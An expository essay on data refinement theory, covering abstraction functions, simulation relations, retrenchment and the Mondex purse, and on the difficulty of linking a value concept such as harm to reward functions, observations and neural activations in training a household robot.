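# Abstraction functions between human value concepts and the states an AI system is trained on

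## Data refinement, value concepts and training states

"The assistant must not harm people" is a typical rule in a safety specification, the document in which developers set down what an AI system may and may not do. Harm is a value concept, meaning a concept that people use to say what they want or forbid, as are honesty and consent. Training shapes the system's behaviour by working on numbers, so checking whether a trained system obeys the rule requires knowing which numbers correspond to harm. Software engineers worked out how to answer this kind of question for ordinary programs decades ago. Their method, data refinement, replaces an abstract data type with a concrete one so that every program using it still meets its specification, and the proof relies on an explicit relation between the two kinds of data. Developers have at best fragments of such a relation between harm and the numbers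 used in training.

Suppose the assistant is a household robot with a camera, and its developers train it by trial and error. The word "harm" in the rule has its ordinary conversational meaning, which covers things such as a burned hand, a fall on the stairs, and perhaps also a humiliation or the loss of someone's savings. People agree on many cases of harm, though they disagree about borderline ones.

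Training requires a numerical reward. The developers might subtract 10 points whenever a force sensor in the robot's arm registers more than 50 newtons while a person is within reach. "Harm" then refers to such a reading. The robot would lose 10 points for grabbing a child who is about to fall downstairs, but none for handing the same child a bottle of bleach.

The camera image is a grid of, say, 640 by 480 pixels with three brightness values each, which makes 921,600 numbers. Some of these grids come from scenes in which somebody gets hurt, and at this level "harm" could only refer to that collection of grids. But the image alone does not always settle whether it belongs there. A person asleep on a sofa and a person unconscious on the same sofa can produce the same 921,600 numbers. (A text assistant has the same trouble with words in place of pixels: the conversation does not contain what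 the user does afterwards.)

The robot's neural network turns the image into a series of vectors, called activations, each perhaps 4,096 numbers long, and finally into a movement of the arm. The developers did not choose what any of these numbers stands for, so it is unclear whether "harm" refers to anything in the activations.

### Refining operations and refining data

Programmers usually get from a specification to running code in several steps. *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (Wirth, 1978) treats program development as a sequence of design decisions that split tasks into subtasks and data into data structures. The specification states what the program has to achieve, the design outlines how, and the code is what the machine runs. If every step preserves the guarantees of the step before it, the code meets the specification.

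Some refinement steps change only an operation. For example, the specification of a program that keeps a restaurant's guest list might treat the list as a set of names, with no order and no repetitions. One operation, "call a guest", removes any one name from the set and announces it. A designer might decide that the program will always call the alphabetically first name. This is operation refinement, and NUI Maynooth's course material *Operation Refinement* gives two conditions for it. The new operation must succeed whenever the old one does, and from any such starting point its result must be one that the old operation allowed. Both conditions are easy to state because both operations act on sets of names, so the designer can compare their results directly.

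Other steps change the data. Computer memory holds things in some order, so the programmer will eventually store the names as a list. The list [Ben, Ana] can't be compared directly with the set {Ana, Ben} because they are different kinds of things, so whether the program has produced the right result depends on which set the list stands for. *Data Refinement Refined*, by He, Hoare and Sanders, defines a data type as a set of values together with a family of operations on them, where a program can reach the values only through the operations. One data type refines another if substituting it in any program never produces an outcome that the original would have excluded.

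The set {Ana, Ben} is an abstract state, a value in the specification's own terms. The list [Ben, Ana] is a concrete state, a value in the terms of the implementation. An abstraction function (some authors call it a retrieve function) takes each valid concrete state to the abstract state it stands for. For the guest list it fits on one line:

AF([x₁, …, xₙ]) = {x₁, …, xₙ}

The abstraction function ignores the order of a list. It maps the concrete list to the abstract set, because several lists can represent the same set. For example, a set of three guests can be written as six different lists.

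The word "valid" matters because an operation can go wrong on a concrete state even when the abstraction function interprets that state correctly. An example in the University of Washington's *Writing Rep Invariants and Abstraction Functions*, a handout for programming students, also applies to the guest list. Suppose the code for removing a name deletes only its first occurrence. The list [Ana, Ben, Ana] stands for {Ana, Ben} like the others, but removing Ana leaves [Ben, Ana], so Ana is still a guest. The programmer therefore adds an invariant, a condition that every concrete state must satisfy. Here, the invariant is that no name occurs twice. According to He and colleagues, the pairing of an invariant with an abstraction function goes back to a paper Hoare published in 1972.

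A second example from the University of Washington handout shows more clearly what the function contributes. A program stores a playing card as an integer from 0 to 51. Dividing by 13 gives the suit and the remainder gives the value, so 14 is the ace of diamonds. The integer 60 does not represent a card, because there is no fifth suit. A person supplies the link between the integer and the card. If the programmer had listed the suits in another order, the same bits in memory could have represented the ace of spades. According to the handout, abstract values exist "only in our imagination" and not inside the computer.

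Programmers normally state an abstraction function explicitly, but the definition of refinement requires only that a suitable function exist. Clement, of the London firm Adelard, explores proofs that never write the function out, though they must still show that one exists. He and colleagues also drop the requirement that the link be a function. They allow a simulation relation, in which one state may correspond to several on the other side, provided that it meets conditions on starting up, every operation and the final reading of results.

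### What training works on

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses the observation to update its internal state before choosing again. The environment state is the full condition of the surroundings at a given moment, including where the robot and the people are, whether the kettle is hot, who is asleep and who is unconscious. The observation is what a sensor delivers. A policy is the rule that picks an action from the agent's internal state. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and training searches for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of these numbers, E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

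Many textbook treatments assume that the observation reveals the whole environment state. Murphy presents this as a simplification, and it is false for the robot. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the general case with an observation function, which gives the probability of each possible observation in each environment state. The two people on the sofa then correspond to two environment states that produce the same image.

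The same gap affects the reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a reward signal as a possibly random function of the environment state and the action. Under this definition, the reward depends on the environment state, which is where harm occurs. A simulator can compute this reward because it has access to the whole simulated state. A robot in a real kitchen can't observe the environment state directly, so the code that computes its reward has to use measurements. In Murphy's diagram of a small agent in a big world, the agent computes the reward internally by comparing its internal state with a goal.

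A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, built in layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers and computes another, called the layer's activations for that input. Training adjusts the parameters until the final output scores well. It sets no target for what the intermediate activations should mean, unless developers add one.

Developers who cannot write a reward function for what they want may learn one from people's judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method in his title to problems that are hard to specify, and remarks that people often cannot put their own preferences into words. He breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. A reward model is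 typically itself a neural network, and it gives a score r(x, y) to an output y produced for an input x. Its training data are pairs of outputs, with a record of which one a person preferred. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula predicts that people will choose equally scored outputs equally often, and will choose an output that leads by 2 points about 88% of the time. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

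A world-model is a model of how the environment behaves, which an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists it as an optional component. Some agents have a separate world-model, while in others whatever the system has learned about the world is spread through a single network.

An ontology is the vocabulary of states, objects and features that a person or an agent uses to model the world. The same thing can appear in several ontologies. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work with extensive coverage of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI system that models the world at several levels of detail. The system would represent an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would also represent the fact that aeroplanes consist of atoms. The people in the household where the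 robot works have an ontology that includes children, injuries and permission. The robot's world-model contains whatever features helped it to predict camera images or earn reward. These may include something close to a child, but nothing in the set-up so far guarantees that they do.

### The question

A training state is anything that the training process operates on, whether an environment state, an observation or a vector of activations. To relate a value concept such as harm to training states, we need a function that maps each valid training state to the abstract state it represents, which records whether somebody is being harmed and, where the rule makes distinctions, who and how badly. We also need a way to show that a proposed function is the right one. For the guest list, the function takes one line to write, and a proof about a handful of operations shows that it is right.

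The standard training objectives supply no such function. The reward function maps environment states to numbers, not to value concepts. A penalty of 10 points may come from an injured hand, a broken vase or ten small delays at a point each, and the source can't be recovered once the training process has added up the numbers. The expected sum of rewards also puts no condition on R, so the mathematics is the same whether R tracks harm closely, relies on the force sensor with its threshold, or rewards injuries.

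When training uses human feedback, a learned preference model replaces the hand-written reward function, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Each comparison records two outputs and which one the person chose. The person may have chosen the first because the second was dangerous, rude or too long, but the formula for the reward model has no separate term for any of these reasons. Developers can give evaluators written guidelines about harm, which usefully add detail to the abstract side. But the guidelines are in ordinary words, and each evaluator still has to judge how those words map to the training states.

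The concrete side of the relation could consist of environment states together with the observations they cause, or of the network's activations. Arbital draws a closely related distinction for an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make diamonds. The system's designers might not know what diamonds ultimately consist of ("unknown substrate"), or they might know this but be unable to find the diamonds in the system's model of its environment ("unknown representation").

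The concept of harm already applies to environment states, and people have long experience sorting events in kitchens into harmful and harmless. But the evaluator sees only the image of the sofa and has to guess the rest of the state, and no one can list the environment states of a real household the way a programmer can list the integers from 0 to 51. There is also no settled vocabulary for describing these states. A description in terms of people and injuries and a description in terms of atoms can pick out the same events, but they need different abstraction functions.

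Activations present the opposite problem, because developers can read every number in the network exactly, as often as they like, but don't know what the numbers mean. Arbital illustrates this with an idealised agent that predicts the stream of bits from its webcam by searching for the computer programs that predict best. The designers understand such a program's output because it has to match the webcam's format. But even if the program contained a model of the room accurate down to the atom, they would not know the model's format or where in the program to find it. In a real network, the representation can also change during training, so an abstraction function that was correct at one point may be wrong later.

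A function from environment states to harm would determine whether the robot had broken the rule, but a function from activations would show, at most, whether the robot's network represents the rule as broken, and the network may be mistaken about the person on the sofa.

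## How a simulation relation proves a refinement correct

A program can call a guest list's operations in any order and any number of times, so nobody can test every program to show that lists can replace sets. With an abstraction function, it is enough to check each operation once. Hoare published this method in *Proof of correctness of data representations* (1972), which he described as "little more than my belated understanding and formalisation" of other people's work.

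### Hoare's method and the VDM rules

As He and colleagues summarise it, the programmer has two things to prove. One is that the invariant holds after initialisation and that every operation preserves it. The other is that each concrete operation changes the list in the way that the abstract operation changes the set. Write α for the abstraction function, since He and colleagues use the letters AF for something else. If an operation has the concrete version C and the abstract version A, the requirement is

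α(C(c)) = A(α(c)) for every valid concrete state c.

Suppose the list is [Ben, Ana] and the operation adds Cem. On the left of the equation, the code runs first and produces [Ben, Ana, Cem], which α maps to {Ana, Ben, Cem}. On the right, α first maps [Ben, Ana] to {Ana, Ben}, and adding Cem gives the same set. The usual drawing is a square with the concrete operation along the bottom, the abstract operation along the top and α going up both sides. The square commutes if both routes from the bottom left to the top right give the same value.

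A program that runs several operations in sequence corresponds to several squares side by side, and if each square commutes, so does the whole row. He and Hoare (1990), in *Data Refinement in a Categorical Setting*, examine when this step from single operations to whole programs is valid. A short induction is enough for a language that can only run one operation after another. In a typed lambda-calculus, where programs can pass functions to other functions, commuting squares are not enough, and He and Hoare need a more special link (a Scott retraction). So the proof depends on the programming language as well as the data type.

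The Vienna Development Method (VDM) adopted Hoare's approach and added a condition called adequacy. In *Data Reification*, Jones (1990) states that every abstract state a must have at least one valid concrete state c with α(c) = a. This condition is needed because Hoare's equation only concerns valid concrete states, so a representation with no valid states would satisfy it.

Jones describes a student project to design a dictionary for a spelling checker. The students stored the words as nested tables with one letter per level, so "and" and "ant" shared the entries for "a" and "n" and then split. A word ended only where the tables ended, so the dictionary could not contain both "an" and "and". No abstraction function could have fixed this, and the students had to add a marker for the end of a word. In Jones's experience, checking adequacy uncovers important errors more often than checking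 the individual operations does.

But adequacy also rules out some correct programs. Another of Jones's examples is a table that assigns an address to each symbol in a program. The specification allows any unused address, so an implementation that assigns 1, 2, 3 and so on is correct. It fails adequacy, however, because it can't represent some of the abstract states, such as a table with a single symbol at address 7. Jones handles such cases with a more general rule, which replaces the abstraction function with a relation and drops adequacy.

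### Complete programs and the three conditions

He and colleagues use relations from the start. They give a data type an initialisation and a finalisation as well as states and operations. The initialisation takes a value from a global data space, which lies outside the data type, and produces a state. The finalisation takes a state and produces a value in the global space. *Derivation of Z Refinement Proof Rules* (Cooper, Stepney and Woodcock, 2002) explains that the global space is necessary because a fair comparison of two data types has to use results that both deliver in a common form.

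A complete program initialises the data type, runs some operations and finalises. It therefore relates global values to global values, and the states in between no longer appear. Take an abstract type and a concrete type with the same global space and the same operation names. The concrete type refines the abstract type if, for every complete program,

P_C ⊆ P_A

where P_C is the program with the concrete operations and P_A is the same program with the abstract ones. The concrete program adds no results for any input. It may have fewer, because a specification can leave choices open, such as which guest to call.

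To allow for such choices, He and colleagues treat every operation as a relation, a set of pairs that each contain a state before the operation and a possible state after it. They assume that these relations are total, so every state has at least one possible successor. P;Q means "first P, then Q". It relates x to z if P can lead from x to some y and Q can lead from that y to z.

A downwards simulation is a relation R between abstract and concrete states that meets three conditions. In these conditions, AI and CI are the abstract and concrete initialisations (AI does not mean artificial intelligence here), Aᵢ and Cᵢ are the abstract and concrete versions of operation i, and AF and CF are the abstract and concrete finalisations.

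CI ⊆ AI;R

R;Cᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ;R for every operation i

R;CF ⊆ AF

The initialisation condition means that whenever the concrete type can start from a global value in a state c, the abstract type can start from the same global value in some state that R links to c.

The operation condition requires that if R links a to c and the concrete operation can take c to c′, then the abstract operation can take a to some a′ that R links to c′. If R comes from an abstraction function on valid states and the operations are deterministic, this amounts to Hoare's commuting square plus his requirement that operations preserve the invariant.

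The finalisation condition means that if R links a to c, any result that the concrete type can deliver from c, the abstract type can also deliver from a. R doesn't appear on the right-hand side, because both results are already in the global space and need no translation.

He and colleagues prove that these conditions guarantee refinement. The proof is easy to follow for a program with two operations:

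CI;C₁;C₂;CF

⊆ AI;R;C₁;C₂;CF

⊆ AI;A₁;R;C₂;CF

⊆ AI;A₁;A₂;R;CF

⊆ AI;A₁;A₂;AF

The initialisation condition introduces R, each use of the operation condition moves it one place to the right, and the finalisation condition removes it. Induction extends the argument to longer programs and to programs with branches and loops. For a data type with ten operations, the programmer checks twelve conditions to prove a result about infinitely many programs.

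### A set stored as a list

Let the abstract states be finite sets of whole numbers. The abstract type starts with the empty set, its operation "insert n" turns a set s into s ∪ {n}, and its finalisation returns the number of elements. The concrete type starts with the empty list, its "insert n" appends n, and its finalisation returns the length of the list. Let R link a set s to a list l whenever s contains exactly the numbers that occur in l.

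The initialisation condition holds because no numbers occur in the empty list. The operation condition also holds, because appending n to a list adds n to the set of numbers in the list, or leaves that set unchanged if n was already there. For example, R links {3} to [3], and after another insertion of 3 it links {3} to [3, 3].

The finalisation condition fails here. The length of [3, 3] is 2, but the set {3} has size 1, so the pair ({3}, 2) belongs to R;CF and not to AF. The complete program that inserts 3 twice and then finalises returns 2 with lists and 1 with sets, so the concrete type doesn't refine the abstract type, and no simulation between them exists, whatever relation the programmer chooses.

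To repair the relation, we can add the invariant from the guest list and let R′ link s to l if s contains exactly the numbers in l and l has no repetitions. The length of l then equals the size of s, so the finalisation condition holds. But the operation condition now fails at the line of code that caused the wrong final count, because R′ links {3} to [3], the code turns [3] into [3, 3], and R′ doesn't link any set to [3, 3].

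The programmer therefore changes the insertion so that it appends n only if n is not yet in the list. If n is already there, neither the list nor the set changes. If it is not, the list gains one new number and still has no repetitions. All three conditions hold, and inserting 3 twice leaves [3], which has length 1. (Another repair would keep the old insertion and make the finalisation count distinct numbers. The original R would then work, at the price of a slower count.)

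He and colleagues also use the operation condition to calculate what a concrete operation must do before anyone has written it. For R′ and the abstract insertion, the calculation gives the loosest acceptable specification: given a list without repetitions, return any list without repetitions consisting of the old numbers and n. The numbers can be in any order, so a programmer can choose to keep the list sorted. Given [3, 3], the operation may do anything, because R′ links no set to that list.

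### Whether the relation adds an assumption

A correct refinement does not always have a downwards simulation. For example, suppose a data type has two operations, "toss" and "show". The specification flips a coin at "toss" but hides the outcome until "show". The implementation only records at "toss" that it was called, and flips the coin at "show". Finalisation returns the visible face, or "nothing yet" if there is none. Every program has the same possible results with either version, so the refinement is correct.

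After "toss", the implementation is in a single state, "pending", while the specification is in either "hidden heads" or "hidden tails". A downwards simulation has to link "pending" to at least one of these. Linking it to "hidden heads" fails because "show" can produce tails from "pending" but not from "hidden heads". Linking it to "hidden tails" fails in the same way, since "show" can also produce heads from "pending". Linking it to both fails too, because the operation condition has to hold for every link.

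He and colleagues use an upwards simulation for such cases. It is a relation S from concrete to abstract states with the conditions CI;S ⊆ AI, Cᵢ;S ⊆ S;Aᵢ and CF ⊆ S;AF. The operation condition now runs backwards. If the concrete operation takes c to c′ and S links c′ to a′, there must be some abstract state linked to c from which the abstract operation could have reached a′. For the coin, S links "pending" to both hidden states. If the coin shows tails, the proof goes back to "hidden tails", which the specification could have reached at "toss". (A bisimulation, in which the two sides can match each other's steps, is a related notion that de Blanc applies to agents that change their world-model.)

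Upwards simulations also guarantee refinement. He and colleagues show that the two kinds together are complete, meaning that whenever one data type refines another, a proof by simulation exists. They first build a deterministic intermediate type whose states represent sets of possible abstract states. In the coin example, one intermediate state contains both "hidden heads" and "hidden tails", and it naturally corresponds to "pending". An upwards simulation connects the abstract type with the intermediate type, and a downwards simulation connects the intermediate type with the concrete one.

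A simulation relation R is a device for proving refinement, not an additional assumption about the world. The programmer doesn't have to assume that [Ben, Ana] "really" stands for {Ana, Ben}, because the definition of refinement compares the results of complete programs and doesn't use R. If the refinement holds, suitable relations exist, whether or not anyone has found them.

The programmer still has to define what counts as a result. The theorem starts from two data types whose initialisations and finalisations are already given and lead to the same global space. Those initialisations and finalisations are part of the statement to be proved, so a proof cannot show that they were the right ones to choose.

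### What finalisation rules out

A relation U that links every abstract state to every concrete state shows why finalisation matters. In the example with numbers, U links {3} to [3], but also to the empty list and to [8, 1, 5]. U contains no information about what any list stands for, so a useful set of conditions should reject it.

The initialisation condition requires CI ⊆ AI;U. Since AI is total, it relates every global value to some abstract starting state, and U relates that state to every concrete state. AI;U therefore relates every global value to every concrete state, so it must contain CI.

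The operation condition requires U;Cᵢ ⊆ Aᵢ;U. Since Aᵢ is total, every abstract state has some successor, which U links to all concrete states. So Aᵢ;U equals U, which contains every pair that U;Cᵢ could contain. The condition therefore holds for any total operations, even if the concrete insertion deletes numbers or doubles them.

That leaves U;CF ⊆ AF. U;CF relates every abstract state to every result that the concrete type can deliver from any state. AF would contain it only if the specification allowed the empty set to have size 0, 1, 2 and so on, which it doesn't, so U fails. U would pass only if every abstract state allowed all of those results, and then the user could learn nothing about the state from the finalisation.

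The empty relation, which links nothing to anything, has the opposite fault. It passes the operation and finalisation conditions, because the left-hand side of each is empty, but fails the initialisation condition, because the concrete type must have an initial state. He and colleagues therefore don't need adequacy, which VDM needed to exclude an empty representation.

A wrong relation can also be much more plausible than U. Suppose the playing cards are stored as integers, with 14 as the ace of diamonds, and the only operation moves to the next value in the same suit, with the lowest following the highest. The program may start with any card. If R swaps diamonds and spades, so that 14 is linked to the ace of spades, it still passes the initialisation and operation conditions, because the operation treats the suits alike. The error shows only at finalisation, when the program displays "ace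 of diamonds" for 14. A relation for a concept such as harm could also fit every step of a system's computation and still link the wrong things, unless there is an agreed result to check it against.

Operations that are undefined in some states provide a little more information. Cooper and colleagues extend the rules to these operations and add an applicability condition: if R links a to c and the abstract operation is defined at a, the concrete operation must be defined at c. "Call a guest" is defined for the set {Ana} but not for an empty list, so U would fail this condition. The condition would still allow one non-empty guest list to be confused with another.

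Cooper and colleagues say that finalisation must remain total, because somebody can always "pull the plug" on a computation. In their version, the state also stores the outputs so far, and finalisation delivers the whole sequence. The abstract and concrete outputs may have different formats, which they call input/output refinement.

### Keeping the relation a function

Relations make the theory complete, but functions are easier to work with. In *The existence of refinement mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) study a method that keeps functions and adds information to the concrete state. A refinement mapping takes each state of a lower-level specification to a state of a higher-level one, so that steps map to steps and allowed behaviours to allowed behaviours.

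The concrete state may not contain enough information to define an abstraction function. In an example from *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017), the higher-level specification stores the set of all inputs and the lower-level one stores only their maximum. If the inputs are 2, 7 and 5, the lower-level state is 7, and no function can compute {2, 5, 7} from that. Adding an auxiliary variable that records the inputs solves this. In *Refinement Methods due to Abadi and Lamport and to Lynch*, de Roever and Engelhardt (1998) explain that such variables don't affect what the program does next and exist only so that the programmer can write down the function. With history variables, which record the past, the abstraction function method is as powerful as downwards simulation.

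History variables don't help with the coin, because at "toss" the implementation has no outcome to record. Abadi and Lamport therefore add prophecy variables, which predict future states. Here the prophecy variable would contain the face that "show" will reveal, and the mapping could send "pending" to the matching hidden state. With both kinds of variable, a refinement mapping exists whenever one specification implements the other, provided the specifications meet three technical conditions given in the journal version (Abadi and Lamport, 1991).

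A history variable can only record something that was once in the concrete state. A history variable would not help with the household robot's image of the sofa if the robot had never received any information about whether the person was asleep or unconscious.

### When no exact relation exists

Engineers sometimes have good reasons to regard one model as an implementation of another even when the refinement is false. Suppose a specification contains a counter that can grow forever, and the program stores it in one byte, which holds the numbers from 0 to 255. The relation R links equal numbers. At 255, the next increment gives 256 in the specification and 0 in the program, so the operation condition fails. No other relation works either, because code that increments the counter 256 times and then reads it gets the wrong answer.

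Banach, Poppleton and colleagues note in *Retrenchment and the Mondex Electronic Purse* that this happens all the time, because specifications use unbounded numbers and computers can't. One could put the limit into the specification, but each bounded quantity adds cases to the description of every operation, until the exceptions obscure the case of most interest. In a large project, someone else may also own the specification and refuse to change it.

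Retrenchment weakens the operation condition instead. Leaving out inputs and outputs, the condition for refinement is:

if R(a, c) and Cᵢ takes c to c′, then for some a′, Aᵢ takes a to a′ and R(a′, c′).

Retrenchment replaces it with:

if R(a, c) and W(a, c) and Cᵢ takes c to c′, then for some a′, Aᵢ takes a to a′ and either R(a′, c′) or K(a, c, a′, c′).

W is the within relation, which limits the cases the condition covers. K is the concedes relation, or concession, which describes what happens when the operation breaks R. The full version also has a relation between outputs. For the counter, W can allow everything, and K would contain only the case where both counters start at 255 and the abstract one moves to 256 while the concrete one moves to 0.

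The proof for complete programs no longer works with retrenchment, because it relied on R holding again after every operation, and after a concession R may not hold. Banach and colleagues accept that retrenchment gives up the usual guarantees of refinement. The condition also doesn't limit how much K can allow. If K allows everything and the abstract operation is total, any concrete operation passes, much as any operation passed with U. So the value of a retrenchment depends on how narrow the concession is and on a separate argument that people can accept it.

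Mondex, a smartcard system for carrying money that the NatWest Development Team produced in the mid-1990s, is a practical example of such an argument. *Retrenching the Purse* (Banach, Jeske and colleagues) describes it as the first verification to achieve level E6 of ITSEC, a set of criteria for evaluating computer security. That level required an abstract model, a concrete model and a proof that the two correspond, which the team did by hand.

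In the abstract model, a transfer between two purses happened in a single step, and the money either arrived or was lost in transit. The model had to satisfy two security properties: no transfer creates money, and the system can account for all money, including lost money. The concrete model described a three-step protocol between purses over a connection that could fail or be attacked. The abstract model determined immediately whether a transfer would fail, but the protocol, like the implementation of the coin, determined this later. Cooper and colleagues report that the traditional rules for the specification language Z, which assumed downwards simulation, were insufficient for this reason, so they derived rules that also allowed upwards simulation.

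The refinement proof succeeded, but the concrete model still differed from the real cards. For instance, its transaction numbers could grow without bound, while the cards had a limit. A retrenchment can isolate this difference in a concession, which leaves the task of choosing a limit so high that no purse will reach it in its lifetime.

The same answer doesn't work for the log of failed transfers. The concrete model had room for any number of entries, but a real purse had room for about five, and some users will fill the log. The argument for accepting this concession therefore has to rest on whether what the user sees will persuade them to take the purse to the bank, which can archive the entries centrally.

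Clearing the log raised a subtler problem. After storing the entries, the archive sent the purse a code that let it delete them. The proof assumed that different log contents always had different codes, but the real cards used a hash function, which can give two different logs the same code. A purse could therefore in principle delete entries that the archive had never received, and the system could then no longer account for all lost money. Banach, Jeske and colleagues include this possibility in the concession, then defend the design by examining the protection around the clearing operation.

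The last discrepancy arose when a user checked a balance in the middle of a transfer. The abstract and concrete models could temporarily give different amounts, although no money had gone missing from the system. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues describe how the formal treatment avoided this conflict with a modelling trick, observing the balance through finalisation instead of the purse's own enquiry operation. With retrenchment, the enquiry operation can stay in the model, and the relation between outputs can allow for the temporary difference.

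## What a simulation relation for a value concept would need

The electronic purse team wrote both of its models, so it could choose what a purse would store and what would count as a result. To get a similar proof for the rule "no person is harmed", the household robot's developers would need an abstract state space with operations, a concrete state space, an invariant that marks the valid concrete states, and a finalisation that takes both sides to a shared global space. Some of these simply haven't been written, nobody could settle others before training, and the finalisation is missing altogether.

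### The ingredients of the proof

An abstract state could be the set H of people who are currently suffering harm. The rule that H must stay empty is as short as the abstraction function for the guest list. The operations take more work to define. *More Powerful Z Data Refinement*, by Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock, reports that the purse's abstract model was about 20 pages long, including minor operations such as locking a card.

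For the robot, one operation might be "hand over a bottle". Its effect on H depends on whether the bottle contains water or bleach and whether the recipient is a child, so the abstract state has to include contents and ages as well. It may also need to include the type of cap and whether an adult is watching. The developers could avoid this list by specifying a single operation, "act", that allows anything after which H is empty. But then the robot would break the specification whenever somebody in the house was hurt in a fall it had not caused. To exclude such cases, the specification has to cover only harm that the robot is responsible for, and responsibility depends on what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. The abstract side is therefore unwritten, though developers could write much of it for a particular kind of harm.

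Even then, a refinement proof would not be enough for some rules. The purse's two security properties carried over from the abstract to the concrete model, but Stepney and colleagues point out that properties about the flow of information generally don't. For example, a specification might let the robot greet visitors with either of two phrases. A program that uses one phrase when the robot's owner is ill and the other when the owner is well correctly refines that specification, but it reveals to visitors whether the owner is ill.

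Before training starts, the developers know that a layer's concrete states will be vectors of 4,096 numbers, just as the programmer of the card game knows that a card will be an integer. But the programmer also decides that 14 will be the ace of diamonds, and writes the operations to fit that choice. Training produces the operations first, and the developers then have to look for a relation that fits them.

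The purse project shows how much it helps to design with the simulation relation in mind. The proof by upwards simulation runs backwards, and it needed information that the protocol had discarded. Constraints covering several purses at once would supply that information, but independent cards could not implement a concrete model that included them. Stepney and colleagues solved this by adding the constraints to an intermediate model and proving two refinements instead of one, a decision that shaped the whole development.

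The robot's developers have much less control. If they can't find a relation for the activations, they can change the training objective and retrain, but the new network computes new activations, so they have to search again. Using environment states as the concrete side doesn't help, because nobody can list the states of a real household in advance.

The invariant for the guest list excluded repeated names. In a layer of 4,096 numbers, most vectors never occur, so an abstraction function only has to be right about those that do. The set of all vectors that some camera image can produce is an invariant by definition, but it is useless in practice because no one can list its members and it includes the vectors for images of random noise. A narrower condition, such as "vectors from ordinary kitchen scenes", would help more, but the network does not preserve it, because someone can bring home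 an object unlike anything in the training data. Developers therefore can't write a useful invariant before training, or be sure afterwards that the robot will stay within it.

The lack of a finalisation is the most serious gap. The guest list outputs a name and the card game displays "ace of diamonds", so a user can see whether the result is right. The robot outputs arm movements, but the rule is about people. Without a finalisation, even a relation that links every abstract state to every concrete state would be allowed.

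### When the outputs themselves change

The traditional refinement rules assume that the abstract and concrete versions take the same inputs and produce the same outputs. Cooper and colleagues built input/output refinement into their rules, which removes this assumption. Suppose the restaurant's specification outputs the name "Ana", but the program displays the ticket number 17. We can compare the two outputs only after specifying which ticket belongs to which guest.

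Cooper and colleagues divide the simulation relation into three parts, one each for states, inputs and outputs. Write O for the part that links abstract outputs to concrete ones. Let FA take an abstract output to the global output it stands for, and let FC do the same for a concrete output. The finalisation condition for outputs, in slightly simplified notation, is

O;FC ⊆ FA

In the restaurant, the global outputs are the guests who walk up to the desk. If O links "Ana" to 17, the condition requires that any guest who comes up when 17 is called would also come up when "Ana" is called. A proof can check O against FA and FC, but it has to take both as given. If the waiter hands ticket 17 to Ben, the program calls the wrong guest even though its code hasn't changed. The record of who holds which ticket is therefore part of the requirement, and whoever orders the program has to supply it.

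This part of the requirement is easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues observe that the global space near the top of a series of refinements usually resembles the abstract one, so finalisation looks trivial. When the specification delivers a name and the user wants a name, FA does nothing.

Rules about harm are a case of input/output refinement that depends mostly on FA. The concrete outputs are motor commands, and the abstract outputs are statements such as "nobody is harmed". The global space has to be the household, because its residents care about what happens there. The developers have neither FA nor FC. FA would relate each statement to the household states in which it is true, so writing FA down means defining harm. FC would relate motor commands to the household states they can bring about, which depend on physics and on how people react.

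Giving the robot a display that reads "nobody harmed" doesn't help, because the residents want unburned hands. A program could compare the display with the abstract output, since both have the same format, but this would only check whether the two statements agree.

Cooper and colleagues also assume that each output has an interpretation independent of the state. This assumption fails for the robot, because the same arm movement can pass a child a bottle of water or a bottle of bleach. The developers could add the missing facts to the output and record "passes bleach to a child", but that output already describes the household, and they still need a relation between the description and the motor command. Cooper and colleagues' finalisation also keeps only the last state, so a burn that had healed by the end of the run would disappear unless an output had recorded it.

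### How engineers connect formal terms to the world

Software engineers have had to deal with requirements about the physical world for a long time. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which the engineers build, from the environment, where the customer wants something to be true. The machine can affect the environment only through events and states that the two share, such as a switch or a sensor signal. Jackson writes R for the requirement, S for a specification that mentions only these shared events and states, and E for what the engineers know about the environment. They then have to show

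E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S without any further knowledge of the environment.

Suppose the requirement R is that a lift stops at a floor. A sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. These facts belong to E. The specification S is that the machine switches off the motor when the sensor comes on. A rising car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, so it stops 0.25 inches short. If R allows an error of that size, R follows from E and S.

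The argument depends on what words such as "floor" and "car" refer to. Jackson and Pamela Zave settle this with designations, which are informal descriptions of what basic formal terms refer to in the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives this definition, taken from a 1997 paper by Jackson and Zave. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such issues better.

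One of Jackson's designations is

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y

The right-hand side is a recognition rule, which people use to decide whether the term applies. If Jackson had written only "x is the mother of y", readers would not know whether to include adoptive mothers. Even the better rule may have hard cases, so Jackson asks only that it be good enough for the world where the system will operate. The remaining error limits how accurate any conclusion about the environment can be.

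Some familiar words have no good recognition rule. In airline software, "flight" is an example, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts or whether two planes can share a flight. Jackson therefore designates planes, take-offs and landings, and defines a "trip" as a take-off followed by the same plane's next landing. The definition is precise, but it adds no new connection to the world, and a trip is not quite what people mean by a flight, since it excludes cancelled flights, for example.

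The robot's developers could treat harm in the same way. They could designate burns, cuts and broken bones, for which doctors have fairly reliable recognition rules, and define "injury" as any of these. A rule against injuries would be useful, but it would not cover the humiliation or the lost savings, and calling the defined term "harm" would only hide that omission.

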